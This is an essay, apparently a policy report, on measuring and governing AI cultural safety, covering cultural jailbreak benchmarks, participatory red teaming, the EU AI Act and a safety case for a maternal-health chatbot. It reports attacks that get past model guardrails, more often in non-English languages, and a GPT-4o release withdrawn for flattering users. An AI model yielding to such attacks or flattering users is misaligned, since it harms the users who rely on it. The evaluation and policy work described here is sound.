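| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The models did best on the American cases, where 34.5% of attacks succeeded on average and the models noticed 69.5% of the cultural problems. Attacks succeeded most often on the Emirati cases (57.0%), and the models noticed the smallest share of cultural problems on the Indian cases (37.7%). The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on other models during development. The rates therefore help compare models under attack, but don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

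### Why resistance and awareness need separate scores

Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first at resisting attacks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at noticing cultural problems. Suppose a buyer averaged each model's share of attacks resisted with its cultural sensitivity rate. Claude would get (97.2 + 68.2) / 2, or 82.7, and Gemini would get (56.6 + 76.1) / 2, or about 66. The buyer would learn that Claude was better overall but miss that Gemini noticed about eight more problems per hundred scenarios.

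Merging scores can also make very different models look the same. A model that resists 90% of attacks and notices 50% of taboos averages 70%, and so does one that resists 60% and notices 80%. The ministry might sensibly prefer the first for a chatbot that anyone can use and the second for a tool that helps trusted nurses write to families.

Across all ten models, those that resisted attacks better also tended to notice more taboos (the correlation between attack success and cultural sensitivity was −0.74). Three open-weight models account for much of this pattern. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27, which could easily be chance. Seven models are too few to show that the abilities are unrelated, so the better argument for scoring them separately is that resisting attacks requires refusing a hostile request, while cultural sensitivity requires helping a well-meaning person and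 mentioning something they overlooked.

The neutral-safe rate also helps prevent nonsense from being mistaken for resistance to attacks. Choi and colleagues tested 27 local models, built for particular countries, and some resisted attacks mainly because they replied with nonsense. CroissantLLM, a French model, had an attack success rate of only 8.0%, but it did little better than guessing on a general knowledge test. Among the local models, those with lower attack success rates tended to produce more nonsense (r = −0.81), partly because a nonsensical reply can't also be a successful attack. Most of these models also detected fewer than 15% of the cultural problems, so training on a country's language doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to that country's customs.

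### Knowing a custom and acting on it

In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that knows more about a culture offends its members less. They collected about 4,800 descriptions of customs from 22 countries. For each one, they had a language model write five multiple-choice questions about the custom and five requests meant to provoke a disrespectful answer, which gave them 24,000 of each. The requests test what they call cultural safety, by which they mean how respectful AI judges find the answers. Ramsden, the nurse who developed the idea of cultural safety, left that judgement to the patient.

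Three small models answered between 81% and 89% of the knowledge questions correctly but averaged only 54 to 60 out of 100 for respect. A model's knowledge of a custom had almost no correlation with how respectfully it wrote about it (between −0.05 and 0.03). When a user invited criticism of Vietnamese ancestor worship, for example, one model agreed that the expense could be seen as a "moral failing". Kang and colleagues then trained that model to prefer respectful replies that used knowledge of Chinese customs. Its average respect score across the 22 countries rose from 55.6 to 67.6, while its knowledge hardly changed.

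The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The models' knowledge was fairly good for more than 90% of the customs, so it varied too little to predict much. Most of the models were also small or old, and the model that wrote the questions helped score the answers. The descriptions came from China's foreign ministry, an Australian educational site and a training company, so outsiders described most of the countries.

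Respect for a custom is also a debatable goal. A young Vietnamese woman who thinks her family spends too much on the family altar may want help making her case. A model that always defended the tradition would score well on respect, but its answers would favor her elders.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They collected 3,323 norms and labelled each as universal, like the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, like the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. The 975 universal norms came from human-rights documents, medical ethics and similar sources, and the 2,348 specific ones came from 49 countries. The researchers had 21 models label the norms, then gave the models plausible but false statements about whom a norm applies to and asked whether these were accurate.

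Six models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, yet they responded to 40–42% of the false statements in ways the researchers count as harmful. Across all 21 models, labelling accuracy barely correlated with behaviour (r = 0.09). The harmful-response rate ranged from 29.0% to 51.2%, excluding one model that kept refusing the task.

The models responded harmfully in 1.8% to 17.1% of cases when a statement falsely presented a local custom as binding on everyone, but in 44.3% to 86.5% when it falsely presented a universal protection as merely local. A model that makes the second kind of error might agree that a woman's consent to treatment matters only in Western countries. This is closer to Okin's fear about excusing oppression than to the fear that AI will impose Western manners.

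A response counted as "harmful" if the model accepted a false statement or added further wrong guidance, and nobody was hurt. All the norms were in English. GPT-5.5 wrote every false statement and judged the responses, though the rankings barely changed when judges from two other companies scored a sample.

Choi and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and use. Models recognised 83.2% of the problems when users stated the questionable plan directly, but 49.9% when the plan was a detail in a larger task. A company that tested only its model's knowledge of customs would therefore overestimate how well the model applies that knowledge.

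### When the judges disagree

Local people had a larger part in writing the cases in *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). Teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts about their own laws and customs, and native speakers translated them. The resulting 6,448 prompts are in eight languages, and each pairs a short text with a picture.

Each prompt pairs text with a picture, and neither is alarming alone. One prompt asks "Should I gift this?" and shows a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral", so a model that says yes gives safe but inappropriate advice. If the picture showed an e-cigarette that the user was packing for a trip to Singapore, approval would be unsafe, because importing one is illegal there. Raters judge safety and appropriateness separately. On the prompts in Traditional Chinese,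 one system had a violation score of 0 for safety but 0.21 for appropriateness, on a scale where 1 is worst.

The raters agreed much more in some places than in others. Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Different people rated the two sets, and the raters of the Korean prompts were nearly all graduate students, so language may not explain the difference.

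High agreement doesn't prove that the raters were right. Singapore's raters, for example, worked in Malay and Tamil groups, which left out the country's Chinese majority. Low agreement may be informative, because an average score can hide a split between groups such as older and younger women. Researchers should rewrite a question that raters misunderstood, but publish each group's answer if the raters understood the question and have different values.

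Human raters are expensive, so Parrish and colleagues combined several language models into an automated judge. On systems that seldom failed, it missed 61–68% of the violations that people found. If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were harmful, such a judge would catch only 16 to 20. Its results were so uncertain that some grades ranged from "Good" to "Poor". Parrish and colleagues call their grades preliminary and recommend using the judge to sort cases, not to replace people.

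The automated judge in *XL-SafetyBench* did better, agreeing with people on 82.9% of replies to attacks (κ = 0.66) and 87.6% of replies to cultural scenarios (κ = 0.75), although the researchers checked it in only seven of the ten countries. Such agreement is weak evidence that a judge catches rare failures, since a judge that labelled every answer from a very safe model harmless would also agree with people most of the time.

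### Red teaming with local people

A benchmark contains only the problems its makers thought of, but in a participatory red-teaming exercise, people from the places concerned write their own prompts and follow up on whatever looks wrong. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran such an exercise in November and December 2024. It had more than 350 participants from nine countries, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They looked for cultural stereotypes in everyday use, in English and in regional languages. The four models tested were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*.

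*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that participants got past the guardrails more often in the regional languages than in English. The numbers of successes are comparable only if participants tried equally hard in each language. But the finding fits the other evidence that guardrails are weaker outside English, and it came from people who would recognise insults that a foreign tester might miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) explains that the next challenge tested for leaks of private data rather than stereotypes, so it can't show whether the stereotypes have since become rarer.

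Local people had a smaller role in the government institutes' joint test in ten languages, which the Frontier Model Forum's brief describes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants used translated prompts, so the test could miss harms specific to one place.

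The exercise also gave Kenya less control than Singapore. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on its own platform and wrote the guide for human raters. Kenya rated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but it didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The label is somewhat harsh, because the institutes discussed the categories of harm together and a common method makes languages easier to compare. But if Kenyans mostly used another model, their institute had no way to add it to the test.

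The institutes' later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they again translated English tests, this time into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. They used two automated judges instead of one. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

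Inviting more people doesn't solve the problem if they have no control over the results. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found evaluators tend to consult users and advocacy groups without giving them power over decisions. In the invented district, a fairer arrangement would pay the midwives and let them choose some of the harms to test for, keep a copy of the results and repeat the test after an update.

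### Does the score depend on how researchers ask?

Before these benchmarks appeared, researchers often measured a model's "cultural alignment" with surveys. They gave the model questions that social scientists use to compare countries, then looked for the country whose average answers were closest to the model's. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this method. *Stability* means the alignment comes from the model rather than the test's design. *Extrapolability* means agreeing with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. *Steerability* means a prompt can reliably get the model to represent a particular culture.

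Their results cast doubt on all three, and the failure of stability is the most damaging. Suppose people in country X give an average answer of 2 on a five-point question about obeying elders, and people in country Y give 3. A model averages 2.2 when the options run from "disagree" to "agree" and 2.9 when researchers reverse the order. It looks aligned with X in the first test and with Y in the second, though its training hasn't changed. A company could then pick whichever order suited its advertising, and a ministry that chose the model for its closeness to local values would have relied on a result that came from the order of the options.

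Failures of extrapolability and steerability also cause practical problems. A model that matches the district's views on respect for elders may still be far from its views on childbirth. And a contractor can't assume that telling a model to "answer as someone from this district would" will make it do so.

The newer benchmarks partly avoid the critique because they mostly test what models do in a situation instead of asking for opinions. But the results still depend on the question format. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick mistook a local norm for a universal one in only 1.83% of cases when it had to pick one answer from a list. When asked about each country separately, it made the corresponding error for 32.96% of the local norms. Across the models, the most common type of error also differed between the two formats.

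Some of that reversal comes from the scoring. A model that answers four separate yes-or-no questions can attribute a norm to two countries, which it can't do when it has to choose one letter, and a single wrong "yes" counts as an error. Liang and colleagues report the formats side by side, and their results confirm Khan and colleagues' point that a result from one format can mislead.

The other benchmarks test the effect of wording less thoroughly. Choi and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each taboo, which reduces the influence of any one wording. They also found that English prompts raised cultural sensitivity for the non-European languages and lowered it for the European ones, so a model's score for Japan depends partly on the language of the prompt. Parrish and colleagues had systems answer a sample of prompts three times, and raters gave all three answers the same label for appropriateness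 in 72–83% of cases. This measures chance variation rather than the effect of wording, and most of their prompts follow the same "Should I…" pattern. None of these benchmarks fully answers the critique. A developer who wants to rely on a ranking should check that it holds across several wordings and publish the spread of scores.

### A country is not a culture

*XL-SafetyBench* represents India through prompts in Hindi and the choices of two well-educated native speakers. It doesn't include Kannada speakers, who have their own arguments about caste words. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of country and language and that they don't systematically cover dialects.

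Country labels can also make correct answers count as mistakes. Many people in Japan and Korea would be shocked to see chopsticks standing upright in rice, for the same reason as people in China. But if a norm's official source is China, Liang and colleagues count it as an error when a model also links the norm to Japan.

Requiring reviewers to agree makes the problem worse. Choi and colleagues dropped any case that either of a country's two native speakers considered invalid. Liang and colleagues started with 4,345 norms and kept the 76.5% whose labels were confirmed by at least two of three reviewers. Both filters make the scores more reliable, but they also tend to remove disputed customs, such as keeping new mothers at home, and developers need the most help with those.

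Parrish and colleagues address this most openly, saying that a single label can't represent everyone in a place and that later versions should sample states within India and communities within Singapore. Until then, Pluralis has the same limitation in a milder form. Finer sampling will be expensive, because three raters for each of five communities means fifteen per answer. Without it, though, a model could do well on every test for a country and still give answers that insult women in one of its rural districts.

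### Which of the three values do the tests cover?

These tests mostly concern misuse, stereotypes and offence. They cover part of cultural integrity, mainly misrepresentation, but not the narrowing of cultural differences or the taking of songs and remedies without consent. None of the benchmarks directly measures relational autonomy or epistemic injustice, and comparable tests for either seem much rarer. In the nearest equivalents, Sharma and colleagues rated conversation logs for autonomy, and Quaresmini and colleagues tried their formula for lost credibility on a simulated network.

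Offence is easier to test for than harm to autonomy, because a tester can write down a taboo and the correct response to it. Whether telling a woman to make up her own mind helps her depends on her family, which the tester can't see. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming data and concluded that the way these people think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. A response's effect on autonomy depends on all three.

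Testers could still start by scripting a user who begins with her own reasons for preferring the clinic and hands over a little more of the decision in each message. Judges would then check whether the chatbot returns to her reasons or makes the decision for her. A scripted user has no life outside the conversation, so a good result would show only that the chatbot avoids one bad habit.

### What single replies can't show

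Suppose 1,000 women with healthy pregnancies ask the chatbot where to give birth. Every reply is polite and medically sound, and none mentions the midwives. A judge who scores the replies one at a time could pass all of them. The problem appears only when someone counts across replies and finds that the chatbot never offers an option that many women in the district use. The contractor could do this count before release with little effort.

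Longer conversations reveal other faults, such as a chatbot gradually adopting a user's contempt for her neighbours. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) includes multi-turn dialogues in a test of cultural harm covering 12 cultures. But even a long transcript can't show whether a woman who uses the chatbot still visits a midwife, or whether the midwife still has an apprentice.

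To find out, the ministry would have to follow people over time. It could give the chatbot to ten of twenty villages, chosen at random, and make the other ten wait three years. If visits to midwives fell by 30% in the first group and by 10% in the second, the chatbot would probably account for about 20 percentage points of the first group's fall. The fall in the waiting villages is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, because of new roads or younger families moving away. With only twenty villages, the estimate of the chatbot's effect would be rough, and it would be too low if women in the waiting villages used the chatbot on a cousin's phone.

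The researchers still couldn't tell from the number whether the fall was a loss. Before the trial, they could ask women, midwives and families what they hoped to keep and which changes they would regret. They would need to talk to young women in private and report each group's answers separately. Suppose the women said that they would happily stop asking midwives about diet but wanted a midwife at every home birth. Then the researchers would have reason to worry if midwives attended fewer home births, but not if women asked them fewer questions about diet. Evaluators who disagreed about the district's culture could at least judge the results by what local people had said they valued.

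A three-year study would end too late to inform a release decision, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then. The ministry could still use early results to decide whether to extend the chatbot to more villages, change it or withdraw it. It should also record deaths and complications from the first day, and if the chatbot is clearly saving lives, the ministry should offer it to the other ten villages before the three years are up.

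## What would laws, standards and company policies have to say?

If the maternal-health chatbot taught women to distrust their own judgement, or put the midwives out of work, hardly any existing AI rule would oblige anyone to respond. The rules that carry fines mostly concern injury, deception and the most capable models, while the documents that mention culture or independent thinking mostly carry no penalty. One can compare them by what each protects, who decides that harm has occurred, what triggers a duty and what remedy follows. The last three matter most, because a value that appears only in a preamble gives a woman in the district no grounds for a complaint against the ministry.

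### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* draws on European Commission guidelines to explain the conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use a system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort people's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

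The first ban can apply even if the company didn't mean to manipulate anyone. The Commission's first draft covered only systems intended to distort behaviour, but the final text also covers systems that have this effect and protects groups as well as individuals. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities towards expensive medical products.

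Both bans are meant to protect autonomy, but a loss of autonomy alone isn't enough to break them. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm. To judge whether a harm is significant, regulators should consider its severity, scale and duration, whether it builds up over time, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. Some of these factors would support the case of a woman whose confidence had worn away slowly, but she would still have to show psychological harm.

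Suppose the ministry were in an EU country. A regulator could make a strong case if the chatbot invented a warning from a woman's doctor to keep her away from the midwife, and she then gave birth alone and bled heavily. The regulator would struggle to identify a technique if she asked the chatbot to settle every question and it obliged, as in most of the worrying Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues found. The ban would not cover the husband's switch, because a power that nobody uses doesn't distort anyone's behaviour. It also would not cover the end of the midwives' practices if women had left them on the basis of accurate information.

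The guidelines also exclude "lawful persuasion". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the description, which covers arguments that appeal to reason and emotions as long as the system's objectives are clear. Without this exception, a chatbot that urged a frightened woman to go to hospital might be illegal.

National regulators enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation of the law to the EU's Court of Justice. A person can complain to a regulator, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation.

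Lowering the threshold to cover every loss of self-trust would be a mistake. A ban with fines this large should cover only breaches that a company can recognise in advance, and a broader ban would threaten companion apps that many users value. A duty to test for such losses and publish the results would suit relational autonomy better, because after a false alarm the company would have to explain the result rather than withdraw its product.

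### What Europe makes the largest AI companies assess

The AI Act has separate duties for companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". This risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm public health, safety, security, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, gives companies a way to show that they are meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

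Every company that signs the code has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". That definition doesn't cover the loss of relational autonomy by one ordinary person, such as a lonely man who lets a companion app choose his friends.

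Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include public mental health, freedom of expression, discrimination, democratic processes and the welfare of non-human beings, but not culture or language. A lawyer could still argue that these are covered as fundamental rights, because Article 22 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights commits the Union to respect cultural, religious and linguistic diversity.

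The code's criteria would give such a lawyer some help. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it grows with the number of users or is hard to reverse, and the loss of a tradition could meet both conditions. But the risk also has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Agarwal and colleagues found homogenisation with a 2024 model, so a company could reply that it doesn't depend on advanced capabilities. That would be a good legal argument, but it would let the company ignore a problem that reaches more people as models get cheaper.

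The companies decide most of this themselves. They write the criteria for acceptable risk, then give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. The code encourages them to consult civil society, including lay people, but gives those people no vote. Companies must also report serious incidents, which include serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Apart from the breaches of rights, this is nearly the same as the safety engineers' list with psychological harm added. If a midwife retired without an apprentice, there would be no incident for anyone to report.

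Officials could easily improve the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by adding harm to cultural and linguistic diversity to its examples of risks. A company would then have to consider this risk and explain why it was or wasn't systemic. Making it a fifth compulsory risk would be premature, because the code calls for evaluations whose results are a reasonable guide to what a model does outside the test. No existing benchmark for taboos or offence meets that standard for lasting damage to a culture.

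### UNESCO and Indigenous control of data

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, addresses cultural integrity more directly. Its 193 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The chapter on culture encourages governments to study how translation tools and voice assistants affect human language, including whether endangered languages and local dialects fall out of use. The Recommendation covers safety in a separate principle about preventing harm and attacks, and doesn't make cultural integrity part of it.

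UNESCO's recommendation isn't a treaty, and a government that ignores its chapter on culture faces no penalty. UNESCO has since produced a questionnaire that countries use to judge how ready they are to follow the recommendation, and a method for assessing the ethical impact of individual AI systems. In 2025 it published a report from an independent expert group on AI and culture, in time for a world conference of culture ministers in Barcelona. Those ministers can fund archives and protect artists, but they seldom approve AI systems. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

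Indigenous peoples have developed stricter principles for their own data. First Nations in Canada use OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. In the invented district, OCAP would mean that the midwives collectively owned any recordings of their remedies, controlled who used them and for what, could consult them wherever they were held, and stored the files themselves. Mukherjee and Mathew apply the same four ideas to the meanings of words. They argue that AI's poor performance in many languages is an alignment failure, because the communities the systems are supposed to serve never defined what the systems are for.

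The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An international Indigenous network published them in 2019 in response to the campaign for open scientific data, whose supporters wanted data to be easy to find and reuse but said little about who would benefit. A fully open archive of the midwives' songs would meet the campaign's goals but could violate all four principles.

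| | What it protects | Who decides | What triggers a duty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Informed decisions, if their loss leads to significant harm | Regulators, then courts | Manipulation and likely harm | Fines and withdrawal of the system |
| Code for general-purpose models | Health, safety, security, rights, society | Mostly the company, under the AI Office's supervision | A systemic risk from an advanced model | Changes to the model; fines for breaking the Act |
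| UNESCO's recommendation | Rights, diversity, culture, the environment | Each government | Nothing definite | Whatever each government provides |
| OCAP and CARE | A people's authority over its data and its share of the benefits | The people concerned | Any collection or use of its data | Refusal, or whatever a contract provides |

OCAP and CARE have the lowest threshold, because using the data without authority is already a wrong and nobody has to prove injury. But they bind a company only when a law, funder or contract adopts them, and possession means very little after a company has copied the songs from a public website. The midwives' best opportunity is therefore before the first recording. They could license the material for a single model for three years, and require the contractor to train the next version without it if the midwives withdraw consent.

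Collective ownership can also hurt members of the group. Other midwives can learn from a record of a difficult birth, but it is also one woman's medical history. If the community owns the record and the elders act for the community, her mother-in-law might read it. A contract for the chatbot would need to leave the community in control of remedies and songs, and each woman in control of her own records.

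### How governments changed what "safety" covers

Official definitions have changed in several ways since 2023. *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, the British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, covered societal harms such as bias and lost jobs, as well as misuse and loss of control. It also considered the possibility that people would gradually hand important decisions to AI systems. The government could have added two of the three values to that paper with little rewriting.

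When Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, it stopped focusing on bias but kept studying how AI can manipulate and influence people. Its remaining work could include some concerns about relational autonomy but very few about epistemic justice. The American institute's new name uses neither word, and the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Even before the change, its practical work would not have covered a threat to a midwifery tradition.

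The summits went the other way, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit in 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Pillai (2026) reports in *What do equity and justice mean when it comes to AI?* that several panels in Delhi discussed representation, inclusion and whose history and knowledge AI systems use. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research group Digital Futures Lab, argued there that better representation has to come with a redistribution of power. Pillai gives the example of facial recognition, where adding darker-skinned faces to the training data may reduce mistakes but may also help a government watch people it already mistreats.

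Efforts to widen AI safety have produced few binding duties. Companies made voluntary commitments, including some to test in several languages. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that these could become "a mere box-checking exercise" without more research, money and participants from outside rich countries. For example, a company could meet such a commitment just by translating an American test into Hindi.

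In their 2026 survey, Bengio and colleagues classify risks to human autonomy as systemic, alongside effects on jobs. They discuss evidence that people who rely on AI may think less critically and accept its mistakes, and that a small share of companion users become lonelier. Most of this concerns individual skills, although the part about loneliness concerns relationships. Their definition of a safe system mentions only misuse and malfunction, so it leaves out harm from a companion that works as intended for a user who wants it. The survey therefore gives governments a reason to study autonomy but no agreed basis for calling its loss a safety failure.

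### What AI companies have promised

Some companies publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. *Un'alleanza tra le scienze umane per educare l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, compares two of them. Anthropic's constitution is a work of moral philosophy that the company uses to teach its model, Claude, how to act. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the behaviour users can expect from ChatGPT. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had published nothing similar.

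Both documents contain promises about the user's own thinking. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse if they thought about it, which is close to Christman's account of autonomy. OpenAI tells its models not to pursue their own agenda and to present different perspectives on disputed questions. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which addresses relationships more directly.

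A company can set these aims and still miss them. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 already had a rule against sycophancy, but two months later the company released a version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw because it flattered people. The rule didn't prevent the mistake, though it may have helped OpenAI recognise it.

There is no good test yet of whether the passages on reliance in Anthropic's new constitution change how its models behave. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied date from December 2025, before that constitution. Researchers could repeat the study with the same method to see whether users handed over fewer decisions, but the model would also have changed in other ways. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by training two models that are identical except that one is trained without those passages, and comparing how they handle the same conversations.

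OpenAI has also surveyed the public about its rules. In August 2025 it reported that about 1,000 people from several countries had judged possible answers to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, found that the two mostly agreed, and changed some passages where they differed. It rejected or postponed other changes. The survey could show that most people disliked a rule, but a sample of that size might include nobody from a place like the invented district. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which results to act on.

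Pope Leo XIV argues in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, quoted in Avvenire, that people should be able to debate the ethical code that AI systems follow. Otherwise, he warns, whoever controls the systems will impose a moral vision that becomes the systems' "invisible infrastructure". Publishing the code makes debate possible but gives critics no power over the result. A user who thinks that Claude or ChatGPT has broken its maker's rules can usually only complain to that company. Consumer-protection authorities might treat a specific published promise as advertising and punish a company for breaking it, but they would struggle to do this with a vague promise, such as one to be wary of flattening diversity.

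### Would a right to AI give people that power?

In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a right for people to help govern the AI systems that affect them. They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents, and not only planners and investors, should shape their city. Most digital rights let a person find out about a decision or correct it, but they want a *power right*, which would let communities decide a system's objectives, how it uses data and what risks it may take. They suggest local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together.

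Mushkani and colleagues adapt the American planner Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" to distinguish real power from show. In the lowest of their four tiers, people are consumers who may fill in a feedback form. Above that, a company takes some public advice but keeps control, as OpenAI did with its survey. At a higher tier, government agencies set broad rules. They recognise that consultation at any level can become "participation-washing", and that medicine may need technical supervision that limits what lay people decide.

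The proposal would stop the ministry from introducing the chatbot without asking, a problem the other instruments don't address. A council could also respond to losses that don't meet a legal definition of harm. If the midwives were losing their apprentices, for example, the council could change the chatbot without first proving to a court that this was an injury.

The main difficulty is that a district council can govern the ministry's chatbot, but the model underneath may serve hundreds of millions of people elsewhere. If every affected community could veto changes to that model, the company could almost never change it, and if each had only a vote, the district's vote would have almost no effect. The right therefore works best for local systems and for purchases by public bodies. For the underlying model, a community would need something more modest, such as access for its own testers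 and a requirement that the company respond to their findings.

A council also needs limits. Young women would have to be able to sit on it or complain about it without going through their families, and it shouldn't be able to direct warnings about bleeding to husbands. The word "right" suggests such limits because a person can normally hold a right against the majority, and a council that governs by vote decides by majority. Mushkani and colleagues write about individuals and communities together, but a law would have to specify which prevails when a woman and her village disagree.

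### The Cagliari Statement

In October 2026 a group of philosophers began collecting signatures for the *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI* (Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto, 2026), which makes a narrower demand. They object to what they call *cross-linguistic deference*, the tendency of AI models to settle a disagreement between languages by treating the English judgement as correct.

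Japanese, for instance, has two common verbs that translate as "know", *shitte iru* and *wakatte iru*, and Mizumoto has studied cases where Japanese speakers would use one but not the other. A model that used the two interchangeably wherever English speakers say "know" would be fluent but still misuse them. A model would make a similar mistake in the district if it treated the local word for despair after childbirth as a synonym of "depression" and gave unsuitable advice.

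According to Weinberg (2026), *Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI* calls for developers to align models separately for each language, using data on how ordinary speakers use their words. It also addresses recommendations to researchers, funders and standards bodies. It points out that only about 6% of people speak English as a first language, and that decisions about how a system behaves across languages are moral as well as technical.

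The proposal is a useful correction to tests that count every difference between languages as a mistake, but some differences are mistakes. When GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrike in different languages, at least one was wrong, and the safe dose of a drug is the same in every language. A developer who followed the proposal would need to separate questions about what a word means from questions about what happened. That is easy for many sentences, but harder for a word like "harm", because speakers of two languages may disagree about both questions.

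A commenter on the announcement, who signed as an AI agent, raised the better-known problem that if ordinary usage sets the standard, the majority within each language takes over the authority that English had, and dialects lose out again. Contesi replied that ordinary usage need not mean what most people say, because speakers differ in expertise, and that languages deserve more respect than one user's eccentric use of a word.

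His reply doesn't resolve the main difficulty. If expertise matters, someone has to choose the experts, and a panel of educated speakers in the capital might not know the district's word for despair. A dialect also isn't an individual's eccentricity. Çimendereli and colleagues could answer the objection by asking developers to record who uses a word in which way and to keep the variants, as a good dictionary does. Their statement lacks the threshold and remedy that a standard would need, which is normal for an open letter. A standards body adopting it would have to specify how much disagreement from native speakers makes a model's usage unacceptable.

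### A safety case for the maternal-health chatbot

Safety cases, the structured arguments that companies already write in industries such as transport and energy, might turn some of these demands into claims a developer has to prove. The company starts with a main claim about a particular use in a particular place, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so critics can challenge a specific step. A company could use the same method for social harms, provided it can state a claim that could turn out to be false.

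"The chatbot respects the local culture" is too vague. Suppose again that women in the district want a midwife at every home birth. The ministry could make this claim about a trial in ten villages, with ten similar villages waiting their turn:

*During its first year, the chatbot will not raise the share of home births without a midwife by more than two percentage points, compared with the waiting villages.*

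The claim is partly about culture, since it comes from what people wanted to keep, and partly about physical safety, since a woman who bleeds at home needs skilled help. These are the smaller claims it would rest on:

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Women, midwives and families helped to choose the limit | Private interviews, reported separately for each group | Missing, because the ministry consulted nobody |
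| The chatbot mentions midwives when women with healthy pregnancies ask about birth at home | A count over 1,000 realistic replies in the district's language | Missing, but the contractor could do it before release |
| It gives a midwife's report of danger as much weight as a nurse's | Paired tests that change only the speaker's stated identity | Missing, and the current guardrail would fail |
| It still sends women with danger signs to a clinic | Labelled emergencies in the district's language | Missing; results for other chatbots are no substitute |
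| Home births without a midwife stay within the limit | Records from both sets of villages | Impossible to get before release |
| Someone will act if they don't | A contract that names a person with the power to stop the chatbot | Missing, but the ministry could write it this week |

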